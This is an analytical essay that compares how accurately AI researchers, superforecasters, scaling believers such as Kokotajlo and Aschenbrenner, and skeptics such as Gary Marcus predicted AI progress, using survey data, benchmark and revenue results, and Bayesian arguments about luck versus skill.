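Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. The AI specialists' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', while the climate specialists' were less accurate. Although these were different people, specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and that optimism can be mistaken for insight when progress is fast. The same may be true of scaling believers, who were working on or writing about the technology they were optimistic about.

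Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters. They did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so the result is weaker support for Aschenbrenner's advice to trust the trendlines than it seems. Both rules would have missed the jump on MATH.

### Whether the worried forecast better

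Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed paper on the tournament, that specialists were more worried than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's view. The specialists also did better on the AI questions.

Individual scores don't show the same pattern. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the near-term questions and compared the risks they expected by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with expected risk, for AI or for any of the other threats. But the accuracy score seems to combine all subjects, so someone who was excellent on AI and poor on hydrogen prices would look average. The institute's summary doesn't show whether the people most worried about AI did better on the AI questions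 alone.

The tournament may also have had too few AI specialists to answer that. On the related question of when advanced AI would arrive, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median of 2046 for nine AI specialists and 2060 for 32 to 34 superforecasters. In a group of nine, one or two unusually bullish researchers could move an average a long way. For a later panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute sought a broader group that includes technical staff at the leading AI companies.

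### Forecasts of other kinds of progress

Forecasters most clearly underestimated test scores. In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with questions on test scores, computing power, the number of research papers and economic measures. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

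Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in papers. They were also slightly too optimistic about economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies. Taken together, the forecasts showed no general bias for or against AI progress. Prieto doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI. One concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conferences fall. The users were too cautious about progress on benchmarks, which is closer to what believers and skeptics were arguing about.

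Their accuracy was also poor. Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of them scored below zero. Having more forecasters on a question didn't help. Metaculus's own analysis of 152 AI questions also found that its users beat chance but did worse than on other subjects. Steinhardt's praise for Metaculus therefore applies only to its performance on two questions.

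An earlier, smaller series, from late 2019 and early 2020, did much better, averaging 1.77 on its 11 numerical questions. The respondents were leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, who were probably closer to the believers' circle than the crowd in the main tournament. That might suggest the believers had an advantage, but the questions were different and may have been easier.

### Researchers' timelines for particular tasks

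The longest-running surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. For the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and their collaborators asked researchers who had recently published at two major conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. They received 352 responses, but each person got a random subset of the questions, so some milestones had as few as 24 answers.

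In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked the survey's milestones two weeks before GPT-4's release. By his count, the researchers' median forecasts implied that nine should have happened by then, and ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.29). So up to early 2023, the typical 2016 researcher's timelines for these tasks had been about right overall, which is the best result for ordinary academics in the record.

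The count depends a lot on judgment. After publishing, Levermore changed his view of two milestones, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Scott Alexander, who made his own list in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, called the grading "hard and subjective". He judged, for instance, that AI still couldn't translate as well as a fluent amateur, which the researchers had expected by 2023, or handle telephone banking as well as a human, which they had expected by 2022. Many ChatGPT users would disagree with him about translation.

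The question's wording adds to the difficulty. In the 2023 edition, respondents had to say when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe that directly, because if no such system exists, the task may have been too hard or no company may have thought it worth doing.

AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions and received 738 responses (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). ChatGPT came out a few months later. A reader of Levermore's post complained that ChatGPT had reached within months several milestones that the surveyed researchers had put about five years away, and that AI had already reached at least one before they answered. Another reader, looking quickly at the same data, thought many of the forecasts were bad but some were reasonable.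 The median for answering open-ended questions, for example, had come down from ten years to about three. A median of three to five years allows for a few early arrivals, but several at once suggest that the researchers hadn't kept up with language models.

Researchers revised their views after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, forecasts for most of the 32 repeated tasks were earlier than the year before. Respondents now gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. When asked about automating every occupation, the same population gave 2116, although a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job. If the wording alone can shift an answer by about 70 years, the dates for human-level AI are weak evidence of what researchers believed.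 The nearer milestones are more useful because respondents had a clearer idea of what they were predicting.

Researchers had started to expect faster progress earlier than that, before GPT-3. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of a similar population, found that respondents expected many milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. The organisers had reworded many of the questions, however, so the two sets of answers are only roughly comparable.

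### What language researchers thought of scaling

None of these forecasters had to say what they thought of scaling itself. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. The survey ran in May and June 2022, after PaLM and before ChatGPT, and 480 people completed it. The results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that criterion. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

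| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could, with enough data and compute, understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

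The first row has the largest gap in the survey, with respondents thinking that belief in scaling was nearly three times as common among their colleagues as it actually was. The researchers took this as a sign that public discussion of large models did not reflect the views of the field. This misjudgment may also help explain why each side felt outnumbered. Aschenbrenner remembered a few hundred people whom others called crazy, while many academics apparently thought that the enthusiasts made up half their profession.

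Many people who expected GPT-4 to be a great improvement could reasonably have rejected the first statement, so the other 83% shouldn't be counted as skeptics who turned out to be mistaken. The statement allowed for any amount of compute that might exist this century, but only for "established existing techniques", which had to solve every important problem. Nobody can score it, because it has no deadline before 2100 and developers have since changed their methods. The second statement is a judgment about what researchers ought to work on. A person can think that scaling will succeed and still think that universities, which can't afford it, should do something else.

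A few of the other statements were forecasts. About half the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses, would be necessary for some important applications. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because it meant that many people expected a reversal of the trend towards networks with little built-in knowledge. The trend had not reversed by 2023, and the language models that became popular after the survey do not rely on such representations. Thirty percent of respondents expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, in which funding and jobs fall by at least half from their peak, although only 7% agreed firmly. That forecast remains open until 2032.

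The sample overrepresented the United States, where 58% of respondents were based, compared with 35% of members of the main professional association. China, India and Japan were badly underrepresented. Twitter was how 37% of respondents had heard of the survey. These imbalances may have made the results more favorable to language models than the views of the whole profession. Among respondents in the United States, 61% agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe.

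### Sorting people into two sides

The same data suggest that researchers did not divide neatly into two camps. In a separate question, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Since 83% rejected the strong claim about scaling, at least about 40% must have thought that large models were leading somewhere important but that making them larger would not be enough. This estimate is approximate because the figures leave out people who declined to take a side. LeCun and Chollet have held views of roughly this kind, which a comparison between believers and skeptics leaves out.

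People who thought that text-only models could understand language were more likely to see progress towards AGI (a rank correlation of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match) and to believe that scaling would be enough (0.30). They were less likely to think the field was too focused on scale (−0.35). These correlations are moderate. Even at 0.42, one answer accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other.

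Michael and colleagues also looked for the combinations of answers that best separated respondents. The strongest, which they called "scaling maximalism", explained 11.7% of the variation across the survey, and the next explained 5.5%. The first figure would have been far higher if the profession had been divided into believers and skeptics whose answers followed from their side. They concluded that people "cannot be cleanly split into these camps".

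In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute formed two clear sides by choosing 22 participants who already disagreed about the danger of AI. The "concerned" group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. But a person's view of the danger doesn't determine their view of scaling, as Yudkowsky's case shows.

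The surveys and tournaments can't show how much better the scaling believers did than everyone else, because no organiser asked a group of known believers the same questions and scored them separately. They do show that outsiders usually underestimated how fast test scores would rise but still expected progress. Hypermind's crowd, for example, forecast that the best MATH score would rise more than sevenfold in four years. Lifland, who belonged to the believers' network, was as wrong as the crowd about the first of those years.

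## Whether the same people stayed ahead after GPT-4

A forecaster who was right about GPT-3 and GPT-4 through skill rather than luck should also do better than other informed people on later questions. By March 2023 everyone could see that larger models had gained abilities, so believing this was no longer enough to set a forecaster apart. Few of the people discussed so far have since made forecasts detailed enough to grade. Among the believers, Daniel Kokotajlo is the best test, because he followed his 2021 scenario with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner has no known forecasts from before GPT-4, so his June 2024 essay tests only the few hundred people he claimed to speak for. Among the skeptics, Gary Marcus has published the most predictions.

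### Compute

Aschenbrenner's essay gives yearly figures for compute, so that part of his forecast is easy to check. He expected training compute for the leading models to grow about threefold a year from GPT-4's level. In June 2025 a LessWrong contributor compared this with Epoch AI's estimates and found newer models both above and below his forecast. Grok 3 had used roughly twice the forecast amount. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had used a third to a half of it, and the low-end estimate for Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth was under a fifth. His figures also implied single clusters of about 300,000 top-end Nvidia chips by then, but the largest anyone could verify had 100,000 to 150,000.

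The audit still concluded that the evidence roughly supported Aschenbrenner's pace once better algorithms were included. It estimated that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by 1.6 to 6.3 a year. His figure of 3.2 is in the middle, but a forecast about half or twice as large would also have fit that range. Part of the estimate came from published claims about new optimisers, and a commenter warned that few of those claims hold up in large training runs. Aschenbrenner was right that compute would keep growing fast, but the evidence can't show whether his rate was more accurate than a nearby guess.

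### Test scores

Kokotajlo and his co-authors were too optimistic about programming tests. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland graded their own scenario.

In a broader test, the website AI Digest asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast results for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their answers with what happened.

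| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
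| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for test scores were far better than those Jacob Steinhardt had collected in 2021 for MATH and MMLU. The SWE-bench miss may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the tests for at least 82 of the 500 problems reject correct solutions. The forecasters did worse at predicting OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models. OpenAI raised its ratings for hacking, working without supervision, and biological and similar weapons, and the median forecasts for these changes were 60%, 65% and 30%, respectively. Their average Brier score was 0.26, about what the forecasters would have got by answering 50% each time.

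Most respondents thought much as the believers did. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This half did no better than those who expected it later, and if anything slightly worse. So among people who followed AI closely, those who strongly believed in rapid progress were no more accurate over one year. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report had badly underestimated progress in algorithms, came third. Her result suggests that some people are skilled forecasters even though their best-known forecast was too slow, but one contest can't prove it.

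### The expert panel

Kokotajlo's team overestimated progress on one programming test, but specialists outside the believers' circle have mostly underestimated AI progress. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed scientists, industry staff, economists and superforecasters for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. More than half of the panel's computer scientists are professors.

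In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four previous leaders had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems.

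AI progress nearly overtook another of the panel's forecasts within three weeks, this time on a more reliable measure. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can finish 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)). The experts had also put a 50% chance on models reaching eight hours by 2030, which is less than one and a half doublings from Mythos's result.

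On this measure, the believers' scenario has overestimated progress. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* implied that a world moving at the scenario's speed would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching that from the Mythos figure would take more than five doublings in under eight months. The experts' 3.4 hours will probably be closer, though too low.

Some of the panel's longer forecasts will be hard to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected the wording after critics objected. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040.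 That question may be settled early, because in September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems.

### Reliability

In March 2024 Marcus made seven predictions about the year. In January 2025 he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. At his request, a LessWrong member graded the same list, giving 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

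| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Critic's mark | Critic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies undercut one another |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 | Competition was close, but the leaders stayed the same |
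| No robust solution to false statements | 1 | None appeared |
| Modest lasting adoption by companies | 0 | Companies were adopting AI unusually fast |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | Nvidia and others earned enormous profits |

The critic gave Marcus 3.25 in total, though he said 4 would also be reasonable. Marcus called the review uncharitable, and a commenter who hadn't expected to agree with him did on most points. Marcus has a good case on GPT-5, since he had named it as his yardstick and a prediction market in January 2024 put the chance of its release that year at 76%. But he had written "no massive advance", and o1 and o3 were a large advance by almost any other measure. Companies were certainly trying AI, but it was unclear whether they would keep it. Half marks on those two items would bring Marcus to 4.25, well short of the seven he gave himself.

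Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 "high confidence" ones as correct but does not say which one he missed. In nine of the 17, he predicted that something would "continue", such as false statements, copyright lawsuits or meagre profits. These predictions were mostly right but, like most of his forecasts for GPT-4, easy to make.

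Marcus's forecast about AI agents deserves more credit, because the industry was promising the opposite. He wrote that they would be "endlessly hyped" and unreliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025*, describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. But *AI 2027* had also predicted that 2025's personal assistants would be impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and not widely used. The two sides differed over programming, which is too large a field to count as one of Marcus's very narrow uses. Kokotajlo's team expected coding agents to begin transforming the profession, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year.

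In a larger check on Marcus's record, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to assess 2,218 claims from his newsletter since May 2022. He was right more often than wrong, and his specific technical criticisms were the most accurate. This is stronger evidence that he describes existing models accurately than that he forecasts well.

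In August 2025, just before GPT-5 came out, Marcus republished his seven predictions for GPT-4 with the model number changed, and told readers so at the end. The same predictions can therefore be checked against models released years apart. His forecasts that AI would remain hard to control and hard to align with human values still look right for the models of 2026. Kokotajlo's own group wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents. Mythos's three-hour horizon also means it fails about one in five tasks of that length.

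Two of the seven forecasts have held up poorly. Marcus wrote that mathematical reasoning would stay unreliable, less than three weeks after OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. He also wrote that programmers would not be able to reliably connect a model's output to other software. Coding agents now do this routinely by running commands, reading the results and correcting their mistakes. The forecast that GPT-5 "by itself" would not be AGI was safe, but it matters less now that companies sell models together with tools.

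### Money

Believers did better on revenue and investment, though they too were often surprised. Aschenbrenner's figures implied about $300 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2025, and four American companies alone planned about $320 billion of capital spending, much of it for AI. He also expected a leading company's AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. A review in March 2026 called this his clearest miss. Reuters reported that August, citing one source, that Anthropic's rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If revenue doubled every six months, as he assumed, it would reach $100 billion about five months late.

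*AI 2027* forecast revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the company reached about $20 billion. The AI Digest forecasters, who were mostly bullish about AI, expected barely half the actual combined revenue of three companies. Epoch AI thinks they may have started from an outdated figure. But many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even from the correct figure, that growth would have given a combined total of at most $19 billion.

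Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round. He then wrote that company valuations could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October. For 2026 he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, though he said valuations might rise first. By March 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. His repeated forecast that the companies building the models would make little or no profit has done better, since OpenAI was not expecting a profit before 2029.

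### Governments, rivals and the public

The believers' record is weakest on politics. Aschenbrenner expected openly available models to fall behind and secret American algorithms to give the United States a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were roughly three to six months behind and much cheaper. The most capable models are still proprietary, but Aschenbrenner's case for guarding them as state secrets depended on his stronger claim of a lasting lead. Marcus had predicted, with medium confidence, that no company would gain a lasting technical advantage and that American and Chinese models would converge. The two made opposing forecasts on few questions, and on this one Marcus was closer. Aschenbrenner also forecast a formal US government AI project by 2027 or 2028, which can't be judged yet.

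*AI 2027* described China's leadership merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that this doesn't seem to have happened, and suggests that the leading American companies are less secure than the scenario said. It identifies the scenario's biggest error as overestimating how much the public would care about AI. The AI Digest crowd made the same mistake. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by six months was close to the update's current measure of about four months.

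Marcus correctly forecast that the United States would pass little AI regulation in 2025, but this required him only to expect no change.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress on each quantity with the predicted pace. They concluded that 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. A plain average over all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven concerned compute, so they averaged by category and accepted the lower figure.

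They made a less cautious choice on METR's time horizons. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace their model was meant to predict, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer measure of their forecast because readers in 2025 saw the graph.

In August 2026 the team raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the list, including the one they missed on SWE-bench, so some of the increase may come from the new list rather than faster progress. No outsider has regraded the whole scenario, and the team members still forecast for a living, which gives them an obvious interest in the result. They published their errors and a spreadsheet of the individual marks, which is more than Marcus published for his score of 16 out of 17.

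Lifland had adjusted for some of this beforehand. The team's model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but his own median was 2030 because he suspected flaws in the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Matthew Barnett had also trusted his intuition over his model, and came to regret it. The two forecasts therefore needed corrections in opposite directions, and neither man could have learned the right direction from a trendline.

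From August 2026, the team's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a missed date will no longer be clear evidence against the forecasts.

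## Luck or an informational edge

A group has an informational edge if its evidence or understanding lets it forecast new questions better than other people, not only the question it became known for getting right. Kokotajlo argues for such an edge by pointing to how often everyone else has been wrong. He told Collier that he had followed AI for more than a decade and that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". Collier, who describes herself as a moderate, agreed that moderates had a poor record.

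In the summer of 2020, Branwen made a bolder claim on LessWrong. He wrote that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) had been easy to predict for anyone who accepted the theory that intelligence comes from simple units in very large networks, given enough computing power. He credited this theory to Hans Moravec, Ilya Sutskever, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and a few others, and thought even the predicted dates had been roughly right. He was surprised that such an extreme theory had proved correct, and he wondered whether everyone else had been wrong for good reasons, like the ancient Greeks who rejected a sun-centred universe.

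By 2023 Branwen sounded less sure. He wrote that he, Yudkowsky and nearly everyone on LessWrong who had looked at neural networks around 2008 had expected them to take far longer, and that only Shane Legg had got the timing about right. Legg had relied partly on the growth of computing power and partly on his enthusiasm for the brain research of the mid-2000s, which contributed almost nothing to today's language models. So about half of the reasons behind the best early forecast on Branwen's list were wrong. Even when a theory makes events easy to predict, it helps only forecasters who know in advance to choose it.

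### Paying attention early

Kokotajlo describes his own advantage more modestly. A LessWrong reader, Thane (2025), asked him whether he had made unusually good predictions in 2021 or basic ones about things nobody else was watching. Kokotajlo answered that making basic predictions about such things is the best way to make unusually good ones. He also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought his 2021 scenario "about right" when he published it.

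That recollection came four years later, and friends tend to judge each other's essays generously. If it is accurate, though, staff at two companies already expected something like the chatbots and agents that followed. Some of the credit Kokotajlo gets for originality would then belong to the people around him.

An advantage from watching the right thing shrinks when other people start watching it too. The 2021 scenario had seemed remarkable, but Thane found *AI 2027* ordinary, close to what well-informed people on Twitter already expected. Kokotajlo guessed that two-thirds of the difference came from how much Thane had learned since 2021, and one-third from the new scenario's greater caution.

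### Ten successes or one

The believers' correct forecasts are good evidence of skill only if they answered separate questions. Suppose a skilled group gets a yes-or-no forecast right 90% of the time and a lucky group gets it right 50% of the time. After *s* independent successes and *f* independent failures, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a group is skilled:

$$\text{odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{s} \times \left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^{f}$$

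Ten independent successes multiply the odds that the group is skilled by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. If all ten follow from one bet, a lucky group still has a 50% chance of getting all ten right and a skilled group a 90% chance, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.8. A reader who starts with a 20% belief that the group is skilled, which is odds of 0.25, would end at about 99% in the first case and 31% in the second.

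| Independent successes | Odds multiplied by | Belief that the group is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 45% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 59% |
| 5 | 19 | 83% |
| 10 | 357 | 99% |

Most of the believers' successes came from one bet. Anyone who decided in 2020 that the loss curve would not bend and that test scores would follow it was right about PaLM, GPT-4 and most benchmarks without making another decision.

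They also got a few things right that this bet did not settle. Loss could have kept falling without bringing useful abilities, as nost argued in 2021, and customers might not have paid enough to cover the cost of training. Kokotajlo predicted that models would improve by writing notes to themselves, and Branwen predicted that parameter counts would stop growing. Three or four separate successes seems a fair count, though another reader could defend two or six. Four successes would raise the 20% belief to 72%.

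Failures lower the belief quickly, because one independent failure cancels nearly three successes. With four successes and one failure the belief is 34%, and with two failures it is 10%. Assuming 90% accuracy is harsh on the believers, since hardly anyone is right that often on hard questions. If a skilled group is instead right 70% of the time, four successes and two failures raise the belief only from 20% to 26%.

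On some questions, a lucky group would be right more than 50% of the time. By 2021 an informed person with no theory would probably have given better than even odds that the next model would beat the last. If such a person is right 80% of the time and a group with an edge is right 90% of the time, even ten independent successes raise the probability that the group has an edge only to 45%. Correct forecasts are the strongest evidence of an edge when informed people thought the outcome unlikely, such as a score of 50% on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022. Eli Lifland, who belonged to the believers' network, made a forecast on that question and, like the crowd, got it wrong.

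### Why the winners stand out

People also examine records because they look good, which can make luck look like skill. Suppose 20 people each hold a different theory about the future of AI, and each theory has an independent 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and anyone who is right will seem to have had foresight. The field in 2020 did contain rival theories with committed supporters. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen describes DeepMind's theory as a plan to reproduce the mammalian brain module by module, which he expected to take another decade or two. If that plan had produced the first useful chatbot, people might now be crediting DeepMind's researchers with foresight.

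Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. People who weigh all the evidence rarely predict extreme outcomes, while people who trust their intuition or are enthusiastic about every new product predict them often. Suppose 100 people forecast ten technologies, one of which will be a huge success. Ten enthusiasts predict a huge success for all ten. The other 90 never predict a huge success for a technology that fails to become one, but each has only a 5% chance of predicting the one that does. On average, 14 or 15 people predict the success correctly, and ten of them are the enthusiasts, who were wrong about the other nine technologies.

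The two researchers found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. In three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, the forecasters who had big successes by going against the consensus performed worst over the long term, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

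The best-known believers don't fit the type very well. Branwen expected no major progress in self-driving cars, and Kokotajlo wrote that AI would not speed up the world economy by 2026. An enthusiast for everything would have predicted the opposite in both cases. The comparison with the economists is also loose, because they faced similar questions every quarter and could soon show whether they were consistently good. The scaling believers have had only a few years and one main trend. But the warning applies to people who are known only for believing in GPT-3.

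The believers' success also looks more impressive when they remember more opposition than they faced. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalls a consensus that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing. That was nostalgebraist's view, but many LessWrong readers upvoted Kokotajlo's reply to it.

### Who paid for the trend

An early success can also provide resources for the next one. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reviews models in which early winners receive rewards that amplify small differences due to chance. One of its examples is a study of 8,297 acts in the American music charts. Acts that reached the top 20 did worse with their next single, on average, than acts that had peaked between 22 and 30. Top-20 hits often depend partly on word of mouth, which musicians can't repeat at will.

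OpenAI's early results attracted money in a similar way. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, five months after GPT-2, and GPT-3 followed the next year. Branwen describes a loop in which larger models show new abilities, which bring in funding for still larger models. He thinks this is why OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, had to change its corporate form. He quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas behind deep learning already existed, but that data, compute and the conviction that those ideas would work had been missing.

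When the believers predicted that training runs would get bigger, they were partly forecasting their own behaviour, since they had a good deal of control over how fast compute would grow. OpenAI, for example, could decide to spend over $100 million on GPT-4. The believers had little control over what the extra compute would do, so the prediction that GPT-4's loss would land on the curve was a real test.

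Even the second kind of success depends on funding. If GPT-3 had disappointed investors, OpenAI might never have trained GPT-4, and nobody would have learned whether the scaling curve continued past GPT-3. People see long records mostly for trends that kept attracting money. But this can't explain why the loss matched the predicted curve each time somebody did fund a larger model.

Laboratory leaders also had reasons to sound confident. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Willison (2024), argued in December 2024 that insiders' views probably deserve less weight than other people's because insiders gain commercially from them. Their example, in a longer extract copied by jsr6720 in *AI Hype machine*, is Sutskever, who had reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money. He later founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with much less capital, and then began to say that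 the data for pretraining was running out.

The facts fit that reading, but they also fit an honest change of mind. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten warned that discounting forecasts by guessing at motives is easy to justify and often misleading, and that people's statements and records are better guides. That's fair for registered predictions such as the loss forecast, but less helpful for an interview in which a chief executive gives no number.

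### Bets that failed

The circle's clearest failure was its extrapolation of growth in training compute. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. The last point on its chart was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go. OpenAI wrote that the trend might continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon, but it had already almost stopped.

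| Model | Months after AlphaGo Zero | Growth in compute if the trend had held | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31 | about 550-fold | about 2-fold |
| GPT-4 | 58 | about 140,000-fold | 50- to 250-fold |

OpenAI did caution that past trends can't show how long a trend will last. But according to Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, the company's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, had used the compute trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. Garfinkel pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If an unsustainable rise in compute had produced the recent successes, progress should slow once the rise ended.

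Carey (2018) warned within two months of OpenAI's post that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. *On AI and Compute* repeats his estimate that the compute a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in the largest experiments, with companies making up the difference by spending more. With compute doubling every 3.5 months, spending on the largest run would have had to grow six- to ninefold a year. Carey was right about the trend he was criticising, but Jerome Pesenti of Facebook, who made much the same argument in 2019, was wrong about GPT-4.

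OpenAI therefore published two straight-line trends within two years. The compute trend broke almost at once, while the loss trend held across several orders of magnitude. A forecaster who simply trusted trendlines would have extrapolated both. One who looked at the causes could have told them apart, because the compute trend depended on budgets that had to run out and the loss trend depended on how networks learn. GPT-3 could still be a great advance with only twice AlphaGo Zero's compute because language models had been small until then, and OpenAI was catching up with the compute others had already used on Go.

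The second failed bet was that reinforcement learning in games and simulations would lead to agents. OpenAI's best-known project in early 2019 was a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and OpenAI also trained robot hands in simulation. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario still relied on games, which he now counts as an error. Reinforcement learning became a main method again in 2024, with mathematics and code in place of games, so this bet failed less completely than the one on the compute trend.

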